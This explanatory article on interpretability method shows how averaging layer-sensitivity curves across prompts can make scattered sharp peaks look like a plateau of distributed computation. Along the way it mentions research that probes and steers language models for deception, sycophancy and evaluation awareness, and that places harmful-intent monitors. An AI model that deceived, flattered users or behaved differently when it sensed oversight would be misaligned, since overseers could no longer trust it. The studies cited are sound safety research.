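# Averaged layer-sensitivity curves: telling distributed computation from sharp peaks that differ between prompts

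## What a layer-sensitivity curve is and how plateaus are read

A layer-sensitivity curve plots how much a neural network's output changes when researchers interfere with each layer in turn. Interpretability researchers use these curves to find where in a language model a process takes place, such as recalling a fact or detecting that a request is dangerous. They usually average the curve over many prompts. A sharp peak in the average suggests that a few layers carry out the process. A plateau, which is a run of neighbouring layers with nearly equal effect, suggests that many layers contribute. A plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average can be flat even when no individual prompt's curve is flat.

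### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, so that if $h_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP, then

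$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l.$$

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and notes that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. A fact that enters the stream at layer 10 is therefore still there at layers 11 and 12, where it can still be interfered with.

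### Ways to intervene at a layer

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Skipping a layer is zero ablation of the whole layer, so the residual stream passes by unchanged ($h_{l+1} = h_l$). Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped the layers of several models one at a time and found that skipping the first layer was catastrophic, while skipping a middle layer did little damage.

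Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, adding a steering vector to push the residual stream towards a behaviour and checking whether the output shows that behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one of their vectors by subtracting the mean activation on honest examples from the mean activation on deceptive ones. They scaled it so that adding one unit to the average honest activation gives the average deceptive one.

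These interventions measure different things, so their curves can differ, and a curve is hard to interpret without knowing which intervention produced it. Patching tests whether the information at a layer is enough to restore an answer, and ablation tests whether the model needs the component. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For one of its attention heads, on a simple multiplication task, ablation did the most harm at layer 0, while patching had its largest effect at layer 6.

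### From one prompt to an average

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer with the saved clean one, for instance at the last token of the landmark's name. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation at that layer carries information that matters for the answer.

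To quantify this, researchers often use the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Suppose the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching layer 14. Patching has recovered (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5 of the drop caused by the corruption. Repeating the patched run for every layer and plotting the results in layer order gives the curve for this prompt. Other studies use the probability of the right answer, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved.

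In general, let $M_i(l)$ be the output measure for prompt $i$ with the intervention at layer $l$, and $M_i^{\text{base}}$ the same measure without the intervention (for patching, in the corrupted run). The per-prompt curve is

$$S_i(l) = M_i(l) - M_i^{\text{base}},$$

divided, where the study normalizes, by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run. The layer at which $S_i$ is highest is the prompt's peak depth. The averaged curve over $N$ prompts is

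$$m(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(l).$$

The average runs over prompts at each layer separately. Its value at layer 15 is the mean of every prompt's value at layer 15, regardless of where each prompt's curve peaks.

### What researchers infer from the shape

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) states the usual reading as a rule: a large gap between the best score and the mean score over layers implies a layer-localized signal. The scores measure how well probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, perform at each layer of twenty models on a test related to oversight. In the one-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.2, for example, the best layer scores 0.86 and the mean over layers is 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A probe curve involves no intervention, and its scores describe a whole dataset rather than any one prompt, but the inference from the curve's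 shape to the signal's location is the same as for a layer-sensitivity curve.

Gupta and colleagues draw the matching inference from a flat curve. When they replaced the entire residual stream at a given depth with its value from the clean run, the prediction recovered by about 100% at every layer, which they call consistent with a highly distributed representation. But this result was almost guaranteed, because once the whole stream has its clean value, every later layer computes exactly what it did in the clean run, however concentrated or distributed the original computation was. Patching can distinguish between layers only when it replaces just part of the stream, such as the vector at one token.

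People decide where to steer and monitor models based on how they read these curves. Bajwa and Poesio swept the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a steering vector and concluded that the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so they steered a block of five layers at once: 11–15 for deception, and 6–10 for both awareness of high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). But they averaged the effect over transcripts before comparing layers, so the sweep can't show whether each transcript responds across the whole block or at only one layer inside it. For detection they chose the best single layer for each behaviour: 12 for deception, 20 for awareness of high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. The last two are ten and nine layers past the end of the block they steered.

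*PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, describes traits as distributed over many layers but steers at only one. In its sweep of five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten trait vectors, layer 20 gave the highest average score and the best score for eight of the ten. Steering at a fixed layer is reasonable if that layer works best for most prompts, but otherwise it is a compromise that may suit few of them. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best steering layer can vary substantially between inputs.

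Monitoring also requires choosing a layer. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares probes for harmful requests in twelve models. It finds flat profiles in three model families, so the exact layer hardly affects the headline score there. The choice matters much more in Qwen2.5, where probes that project activations onto a single direction fall below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while the chosen layer, 22, gives 0.975 in the instruction-tuned version. A flat profile is useful whatever its cause if the operator only wants overall accuracy, but it doesn't show whether neighbouring layers catch the same requests.

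### The middle-layer site for facts

Much of this practice follows *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), using ten noise samples per prompt. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and recorded how much the probability rose. They call this rise the indirect effect and its mean over prompts the average indirect effect. At a fixed token position, these are $S_i(l)$ and $m(l)$.

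The average effect was strong at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, just before the answer, as expected. It was also strong at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. There it peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise. Meng and colleagues then traced the MLP and attention parts of the layers separately, restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, which itself smooths the curve. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and only 1.6 for attention.

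From this they inferred that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored information about a subject and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. They called this mechanism localized, meaning localized to a range of layers. They conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well and tested this by editing the weights of just one, though whether a trace predicts the best layer to edit is a separate question.

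The study also contains signs that the average hides differences between prompts. When Meng and colleagues took the most effective layer for each prompt at the subject's last token, the probability of the right answer averaged 19.5%. At the single layer that did best across all prompts, it averaged 15.0%. The two figures would be equal if every prompt peaked at the same layer, so some prompts must peak at other layers, although chance fluctuations in single traces also raise the 19.5% figure. In some prompts, the subject's last token is not the decisive one. For a question about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Mitsubishi" was decisive and "Electric" had little effect. The 95% confidence intervals around the averaged curves show how precisely the mean is estimated from 1,000 prompts, not how much the prompts differ.

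The peak also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a related one instead of adding noise. The clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 was no longer salient, and over a range of settings noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. They do not conclude that the original peak is an illusion, but a curve may be flat because of the corruption method, even without averaging.

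Lad and colleagues averaged much more widely, measuring the effect of skipping and swapping layers over one million tokens of mixed text. They interpret the results, together with other evidence, as four stages, from assembling words out of tokens to sharpening the final prediction. They attribute the flat, low middle of their skipping curves partly to redundancy, because many layers contribute to the same prediction and skipping one has little effect. They add that the stages are aggregate patterns and that any particular kind of token probably follows a more individual pattern.

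### A broader band in a larger model

Meng and colleagues had already linked the width of a region to the number of layers in a model. They compared GPT-2 XL with a 44-layer and a 28-layer model and noticed that attention mattered more in the first layers of the shallower models. They suggested that these models had too few layers to spread that step out. A 2026 study applies the same idea to a whole stage of reasoning.

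Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used mathematical word problems and symbolic patterns to look for the layers that turn the words of a problem into abstract relations. In one set of experiments, they skipped a source layer $s$, either throughout a run or only while the model processed the prompt, and measured how much each later layer $l$'s update changed relative to its normal size. In another, they subtracted layer $s$'s update from the input of layer $l$ and recomputed only layer $l$. The resulting maps are closely related to a layer-sensitivity curve, but they measure changes inside the network rather than in its output.

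In both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the strongest disturbances came from interior layers. The sensitive band was compact in the smaller model and broader in the larger one. Zhang and colleagues find this unsurprising because a model with more layers can spread the same stage over more of them. Their explanation assumes that a wider band in the map means the computation itself is spread over more layers.

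The difference in depth is too small to support much of that explanation. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Qwen3-14B has 40, so a nine-layer band stretched in proportion would become ten layers wide. The larger model also has 40 attention heads per layer, compared with 32 in the smaller, and its computation may well be organized differently. Even then, we would not know the shape of the individual cases. For the layer-skipping maps, Zhang and colleagues average each layer's contribution over the positions of a generated sequence before they compare it with the disturbed version. A broad band could therefore arise if different steps of one solution, or different problems, depended on narrow sets of layers at different depths.

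A plateau in an averaged curve can arise in two ways. Many layers may matter for each prompt, which means the computation is distributed. Alternatively, each prompt may have one sharp peak, with the peaks at different depths. The plateau is then an aggregation artifact, a feature of the average that few or none of the per-prompt curves have. The averaged curve can look identical in both cases because it keeps only one number per layer, not each prompt's contribution to it.

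## Working out how scattered peaks average into a plateau

Suppose that every prompt's curve has the same shape and only the peak depth differs. Let $f(d)$ be the effect at a distance of $d$ layers from the peak, and let $p_i$ be the peak depth of prompt $i$. The per-prompt curve is then

$$S_i(l) = f(l - p_i).$$

Prompts with the same peak depth have identical curves, so the average can be taken group by group. If $g(p)$ is the share of prompts that peak at layer $p$, then

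$$m(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(l-p_i) = \sum_p g(p)\, f(l-p).$$

The sum on the right is the convolution of $f$ with $g$. You can build it by hand by drawing a copy of the bump at each peak depth, scaling each copy by the share of prompts that peak there, and adding the copies layer by layer. The average has several small bumps if the peak depths are far apart, but the copies merge if they are close together. The averaged curve is therefore a blurred histogram of the peak depths, and it has a plateau wherever that histogram is roughly flat.

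Shifting a bump sideways doesn't change its total effect (the sum of its values over all layers), provided the bump doesn't run off either end of the model. The averaged curve therefore has the same total as each per-prompt curve, so it must get lower as it gets wider. If the bump never goes below zero, its width can be measured by its standard deviation, and the squared standard deviation of the averaged curve is that of $f$ plus that of the peak depths.

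Real prompts won't all produce curves of the same shape. If the shape varies independently of the peak's depth, the formula still holds on average, with $f$ replaced by the mean shape around the peak. If later peaks are also taller, the average tilts upwards towards the later layers and is no longer an exact convolution, but the individual peaks still overlap and merge.

### A 32-layer example

In this example, the model has 32 layers, and each prompt's sensitivity curve is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and standard deviation 1 layer. Its height $d$ layers from the peak is therefore $f(d) = e^{-d^2/2}$. One twelfth of the prompts peak at each layer from 10 to 21. The average at layer 15 then breaks down as follows.

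| Prompts that peak at | Share of prompts | Effect at layer 15 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 15 | 1/12 | 1.000 | 0.083 |
| layers 14 and 16 | 2/12 | 0.607 | 0.101 |
| layers 13 and 17 | 2/12 | 0.135 | 0.023 |
| layers 12 and 18 | 2/12 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| layers 10, 11, 19, 20 and 21 | 5/12 | below 0.001 | 0.000 |

The contributions add up to 0.209. The sum is between 0.208 and 0.209 at every layer from 12 to 19. Outside that range, the curve falls to 0.197 at layers 11 and 20, 0.146 at layers 10 and 21, and 0.063 at layers 9 and 22. The plot shows a plateau at about 0.21 with short slopes on either side. Yet at layer 15, seven prompts in twelve show almost no effect, three show a large one, and none is near 0.21.

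The curve would still look flat with six different peak depths instead of twelve. If the peaks fell at every second layer, the middle of the curve would ripple between 0.206 and 0.212, which is too small a change to notice in a noisy plot.

Suppose that every prompt in a second dataset has the plateau itself as its curve, at 0.21 from layer 12 to layer 19 with the same slopes. Because these curves are identical, their average is also the plateau. The two datasets therefore have the same averaged curve, even though each prompt depends on two or three layers in the first and weakly on about a dozen in the second. Any mixture of the two also has this average.

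Intermediate cases can also produce the same averaged curve. Convolution gives the same result in either order, so the spread of the peaks and the width of the bump can be swapped. If each prompt has a flat block 12 layers wide and 0.209 high, and the middle of the block varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about one layer, the averaged curve is again identical.

Collecting more prompts doesn't help tell the two datasets apart, because it only makes the estimate of their shared mean more precise. With 1,200 prompts in the first dataset, the 95% confidence interval around the plateau would already be about ±0.018.

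Bigot and Gadat (2010), in *A deconvolution approach to estimation of a common shape*, study how to recover a shared curve like $f$ from noisy curves with random sideways shifts. They break the curve into waves of different lengths. Averaging multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor of at most 1, which depends only on the distribution of the shifts and tends to be smaller for shorter waves. If the distribution is known, dividing the average's waves by these factors undoes the blur, but it also magnifies the noise wherever a factor is small. Bigot and Gadat prove that the best achievable accuracy gets worse the faster the factors shrink as the waves get shorter.

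Their proof assumes that no factor is zero. In the 32-layer example, some are. For example, a wave that repeats every 12 layers disappears from the average because the twelve peak depths sample its cycle at twelve evenly spaced points, and the values cancel. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the distribution of peak depths in advance. If all prompts peak at the same layer, every factor has size 1 and the plateau is the true shape; otherwise, the true shape is narrower. The averaged curve is consistent with both cases, so a researcher has to estimate the shifts from the individual curves.

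### Steps average into a ramp

Some per-prompt curves have a step instead of a peak. The effect is near zero up to some layer and near one from there on, or the reverse, as often happens when researchers patch the residual stream. Let $c_i$ be the layer at which prompt $i$ steps up, so that $S_i(l)$ is 0 below $c_i$ and 1 from $c_i$ onwards. At layer $l$, the average simply counts the prompts that have already stepped:

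$$m(l) = \text{share of prompts with } c_i \le l.$$

The averaged curve is the cumulative distribution of the step depths. If the steps are spread evenly over layers 10 to 21, the average rises by one twelfth per layer, from 0 at layer 9 to 1 at layer 21. This looks like a computation that builds up gradually over twelve layers, though in each prompt the whole change happens at a single layer. The rise from one layer to the next is the share of prompts that step there, so the curve is steeper at depths where many prompts change.

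Averaging steps can also produce a plateau. If the effect steps between 0 and 1 at layer 8 for half the prompts and at layer 24 for the other half, the average is 0.5 from layer 8 to layer 23, even though no prompt has an effect of 0.5 at any layer.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, ran a simulation of this kind for human learning. Each of 50 simulated learners did 100 blocks of a sorting task and jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy at a different point, with a mean of block 50 and a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The averaged learning curve rose gradually. Smith and Ell point out that modelling this curve would mean modelling something that no learner did. Real people showed similar jumps in two experiments. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners by the moment of success, accuracy rose by about 0.4 from one block to the next.

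Averaging can flatten individual changes even when they aren't instantaneous. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives an example of five people whose error rates rise equally steeply as problems get harder, but from different starting points. The average of the five curves is much shallower than any of them.

Averaging can also smooth out abrupt changes in a slope. Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, analysed the amount of HIV in the blood of 46 patients starting treatment, which fell fast at first and then levelled off. In simple fits to each patient, the median slope went from −3.99 to −0.01 per month on a logarithmic scale, and the turning point came anywhere from 0.25 to 2.45 months after the start. These differences in timing would make the average slope change smoothly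 even if every patient's slope changed abruptly. But a model that let each patient's curve bend gradually predicted the measurements better than one with abrupt turns, so averaging explains only part of the smoothness.

Averaged recordings of brain activity often ramp up before a decision, and neuroscientists have argued for years over whether single trials also ramp or instead step up at different times. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity* describes an attempt to settle this for dopamine signals by classifying single trials. A ramp was the best fit for about half of the trials and a step for the other half, but three other lines of evidence favoured gradual ramps. Scattered steps can therefore explain a smooth average, but they are not always the right explanation.

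The same effect occurs during language model training, over time instead of depth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that models make many sudden improvements, but on different examples at different times, so the overall curve of the loss (a measure of the model's error) looks smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that a smooth loss curve is not evidence against sudden changes.

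Kangaslahti and colleagues also found that looking at examples one by one can miss skills. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their loss curves recovered the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a digit. They found that skill only when they split each example's loss into parts belonging to different directions of change in the model's weights. A single example's loss curve can be a sum of several sudden changes. Similarly, a broad layer curve for a single prompt might be the sum of several narrow ones.

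### Estes and the curves that survive averaging

Psychologists were the first to study this problem closely. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces it to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour comes only from individual animals. The classic analysis is William Estes's 1956 paper on group learning curves. As Smith and Ell recount, Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally can't show what the individual curves look like.

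Estes also worked out when averaging does no harm, in a rule that the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* sets out. Averaging preserves the form of a curve if each parameter stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable. Such a curve can be written as

$$y_i(x) = \theta_{i1}\,\phi_1(x) + \theta_{i2}\,\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

where the $\theta$s differ between individuals and the $\phi$s are the same for everyone. The average has the same form, with each $\theta$ replaced by its mean. Logarithmic curves, $y = a \log x$, and quadratic ones, $y = a + bx + cx^2$, belong to this group. Exponential curves, $y = a + b e^{-cx}$, do not, because the rate $c$ sits inside the exponent.

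Psychologists long believed that performance improves with practice according to a power law, which levels off more slowly than an exponential. Heathcote and colleagues later reanalysed individual data from 475 people in 24 experiments. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, the exponential fitted better in more than 80% of the individual cases, while averaging biased the result towards the power law. The same effect appeared in that paper's own data on the sense of balance. The power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible when one curve was fitted to all 921 data points. An average of fast and slow exponentials flattens out later than a typical one because only the slow ones are still changing towards the end.

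By Estes's rule, whether averaging preserves the shape of layer-sensitivity curves depends on how the prompts differ. If their curves peak at the same layer but with different heights, then $S_i(l) = a_i f(l-p)$. The height $a_i$ multiplies a fixed function of the layer, so the average has the same shape as the individual curves and the mean of their heights. If the peak depth $p_i$ differs between prompts, it changes the argument of $f$, and for bumps like those in the 32-layer example, the average has a different shape from the individual curves.

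Parabolas are an exception. The curve $1-(l-p_i)^2$ is quadratic in $l$, so the average of such curves is a parabola with the same curvature but a lower peak. This exception rarely applies in practice, because the effect of an intervention usually levels off near zero away from the peak, whereas a parabola keeps falling.

*Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn repeated lists, notes that the field inferred gradual learning from curves aggregated over participants, which don't always reflect how individuals learn. Moore and Kuchibhotla add that averaging within one animal can also mislead, because the mean for a training session hides any sudden improvement within it. A per-prompt curve averaged over many token positions has the same weakness.

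### Amplitude and phase variation

Statisticians distinguish amplitude variation, in which curves differ in height, from phase variation, in which their features are shifted sideways. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) illustrates phase variation with chemical measurements of 40 wines. Each wine's spectrum has four peaks from ethanol, very similar in shape from wine to wine, but differences in acidity move them sideways. The peaks of the mean spectrum are lower than almost all the corresponding peaks in the samples and substantially wider. Averaging also gives them a small step halfway down one side, which none of the samples has.

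*Curve alignment by moments* (James, 2007) shows the same flattening in the growth of ten boys. Their growth spurts began at different ages, so the mean curve understated the height of the peaks and the depth of the troughs. Both papers are mainly about ways of aligning curves before averaging.

Scatter in the position of peaks can also distort comparisons between averages. Mattes, Porth and colleagues (2023), in *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions*, examined a brain signal that peaks just after a person makes a mistake. Its average is larger when people try to be accurate than when they try to be fast, and researchers had taken this as a sign that people process their errors more deeply. But the timing of the peak varied about a quarter more from trial to trial under the speed instruction, which flattens the average for that instruction. Allowing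 for this scatter cut the standardized difference between the instructions from 0.72 to 0.35, and allowing for noise as well reduced it to 0.06. Mattes and colleagues caution that there may still be a real difference too small for their study to detect.

The same error is easy to make with layer curves. Suppose the per-prompt bump and the distribution of peak depths are both bell-shaped, with standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_g$, and every bump has height 1. The averaged curve then has a height of

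$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_g^2}}.$$

If each prompt's bump has a standard deviation of one layer, peaks that scatter by one layer give an average 0.71 high, and peaks that scatter by three layers give an average 0.32 high. Someone comparing two models with these averages might conclude that the second responds less than half as strongly as the first, although both respond equally strongly to single prompts.

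Even with every per-prompt curve available, it may be unclear whether the curves differ in phase or in amplitude. Marron and colleagues give the example of parallel straight lines, which look the same whether the shift between them is vertical or horizontal. Suppose some prompts peak at layer 12 and others at layer 18. One process may be running at different depths, which is phase variation. Or the model may have two processes at fixed depths, with each prompt using only one of them, which is amplitude variation. The plateau is an aggregation artifact in both cases, but each requires a different explanation of what the layers do.

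### What the height of a plateau can rule out

The averaged curve still excludes some possibilities, provided that effects have a known ceiling. Suppose every effect lies between 0 and 1. Add up a prompt's effects over the $W$ layers of the plateau and call the total its layers' worth of effect, so that one layer at 1 counts the same as two layers at 0.5. If the plateau has height $h$, then

$$hW = \sum_{l \in \text{plateau}} m(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{l \in \text{plateau}} S_i(l).$$

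The right-hand side is the effect summed over the plateau's layers, averaged over prompts. The same average taken over the whole model is at least as large. Since each layer's effect is at most 1, the average number of layers with an effect per prompt must also be at least $hW$.

A plateau of height 0.8 over 12 layers has an area of 9.6. Each bump in the 32-layer example has an area of only 2.5, so no arrangement of them could average to that plateau, which rules out sharp single peaks as the general pattern. A plateau of height 0.21 over the same 12 layers has an area of about 2.5, so it could come either from those bumps or from a low, wide curve in every prompt.

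The bound applies to the mean, so a minority of prompts may still have sharp peaks. If a share $q$ of the prompts have effects at most 2.5 layers wide and the rest have effects at most 12 layers wide, then $2.5q + 12(1-q)$ must be at least 9.6, so $q$ can't exceed about 25%. A wide effect also doesn't mean that many layers contribute to the computation. If a prompt's curve steps up at layer 10 and stays up, every later layer counts as having an effect, even though the change happened only at layer 10.

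The argument fails without a ceiling on the effect, because bumps 3.8 high, scattered as before, also average to a plateau at 0.8. Many common measures have no ceiling. A logit difference can be any size, and dividing it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs doesn't cap it at 1. In the Eiffel Tower example, where the clean run scored 5 and the corrupted run scored −3, a patched run that scored 9 would count as a recovery of 1.5. If the largest effect in the data is known to be $B$, prompts must on average have an effect at $hW/B$ or more layers, which may be a much weaker conclusion.

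Negative effects outside the plateau can bring a prompt's total over the whole model below $hW$, although the count within the plateau still holds as long as the ceiling does. Negative effects also make a low average ambiguous. If intervening at a layer raises the output measure by 0.9 for half the prompts and lowers it by 0.9 for the other half, the average effect is zero even though the layer matters for every prompt.

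If no effects are negative, a low average limits how many prompts can have large effects. When the average at a layer is 0.01, at most 2% of prompts can have an effect of 0.5 or more there, because a larger share would push the average above 0.01. A sharp peak in the averaged curve with almost nothing on either side is therefore good evidence that few prompts have large effects at other layers. A low plateau does not support the same conclusion about the layers inside it.

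The choice of ceiling can change the conclusion. In the study of fact recall by Meng and colleagues, restoring one vector at the best layer raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. If the average had stayed at that level for ten layers, the average peak width would have to be at least 0.087 × 10 = 0.87 layers, because a probability can't rise by more than 1. A single sharp peak per prompt would satisfy that bound. But if restoring a vector never lifts the probability above its value in the clean run, each prompt's ceiling is the gap between its clean and corrupted runs, which averaged 18.6 points. The bound then rises to 0.87 / 0.186, or about 4.7 layers, in a mean that gives more weight to prompts with larger gaps. That would rule out one-layer peaks as the general pattern, but checking the assumption requires the per-prompt curves.

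## Listing the other causes of a plateau

A plateau can have causes other than scattered peaks. The intervention method or the output measure can flatten the curve. The computation may also be spread across layers, or the network may have spare layers that can do the same computation.

Two kinds of intervention help to tell these causes apart. Restoration patches clean activations into a corrupted run, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. Removal zeroes an activation in a clean run, or replaces it with its corrupted value, to see whether the model still gives the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these denoising and noising and stress that they aren't symmetric.

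### Windows of neighbouring layers

Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time when they traced the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a window of five by default. With a window of three, the value plotted at layer 15 is the effect of restoring layers 14, 15 and 16 together. If single-layer effects simply add up, the curve for a window of $w$ layers is

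$$S_i^{(w)}(l) = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{window around } l} S_i(k).$$

With a window of ten layers, a one-layer peak falls inside ten windows and becomes a flat top ten layers wide. Equal effects at three neighbouring layers become a flat top eight layers wide, with a two-layer slope on each side. The width of the top therefore mostly reflects the window. The area under the curve also grows, because each layer counts ten times, so anyone using a plateau's area to estimate how many layers have an effect must first divide it by the window size.

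In practice, restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with joint restoration. Joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15. They suggest that joint restoration may stop corrupted information from flowing through the window, or that several layers may together do something that none does alone. The second possibility would be a real property of the network, so a tall windowed peak isn't necessarily an artifact. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

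### Information that stays in the residual stream

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, defines two kinds of patch. A residual patch replaces a token's entire residual stream vector at the input to a layer. An output patch replaces only what one MLP or one attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) adds to the residual stream at that token.

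Suppose attention brings information to an earlier token at layer 10, and attention at layer 22 copies it to the last token. A residual patch at the earlier token works at every layer between these two events and at no others. The curve has a plateau about twelve layers wide, although one layer wrote the information and one layer read it. The width measures the distance between the write and the read. At the last token, the information doesn't need to move again, so the curve rises and stays high. An output patch gives a peak at the layer that wrote the information.

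*Look Before You Leap* (2023) shows such steps in Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model that had to answer questions about a short text. Patching the residual stream from one prompt into a second prompt before layer 13 did not change the model's answer to the second. After layer 27, the model gave the first prompt's answer, which received more than 80% of the probability shared among the candidate answers. Between those layers, patching could make the model answer the first prompt's question from the second prompt's text. A plot of that intermediate answer alone would show a plateau between two steps, one where the question arrives and one where the answer arrives.

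A residual curve can also miss the layers that compute the answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses between a text in the prompt and what it already knows. Residual patching suggested that the choice was settled after layer 16, but it couldn't show that layers 13–16 had brought in the relevant information. For the answer from the model's own knowledge, the residual curve pointed to layers 18–24, but patching attention outputs showed that layers 13–18 contributed most and that layer 24 suppressed an answer.

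The effects of the two types of patch can also differ greatly in size. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. When the model obeyed, replacing the late residual stream with its value from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, at layer 27. Patching only the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10.

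A layer can cancel part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layer outputs over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones). Outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. Cancellation by the next layer can therefore make a residual curve dip soon after information arrives.

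### Redundant layers and self-repair

Suppose three layers each supply the complete answer. Removing one changes nothing because the other two still supply it, so the removal curve is flat near zero. Restoring any one of them alone in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so the restoration curve has a high plateau over the three layers. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, which is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on.

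In self-repair, by contrast, a component that normally does little takes over when another fails. The backup component's clean activation contains little of the answer, so restoring it in a corrupted run should have little effect. Restoration should therefore show a peak at the main component, even though removing that component makes it look unimportant.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-studied example in GPT-2 small. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", largely through three attention heads. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish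 a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

Compensation can happen without a backup switching on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to those for the opposite verdict, and measured 81 later units that the change could reach. The contributions of 68 units to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the size of the intervention. Of these 68, 52 had opposed the main neurons before the intervention. Removing the main neurons' signal reduces that opposition, which makes up for part of the loss.

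How much a network compensates for removed heads can depend on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model made up for the whole loss, while in the largest about 0.38 logits of it reached the output. One reason is that the heads that suppress the right name lowered its logit by 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had less suppression to lift. A small model's removal curve can therefore be lower and flatter than a large model's even if the removed heads contribute equally in both.

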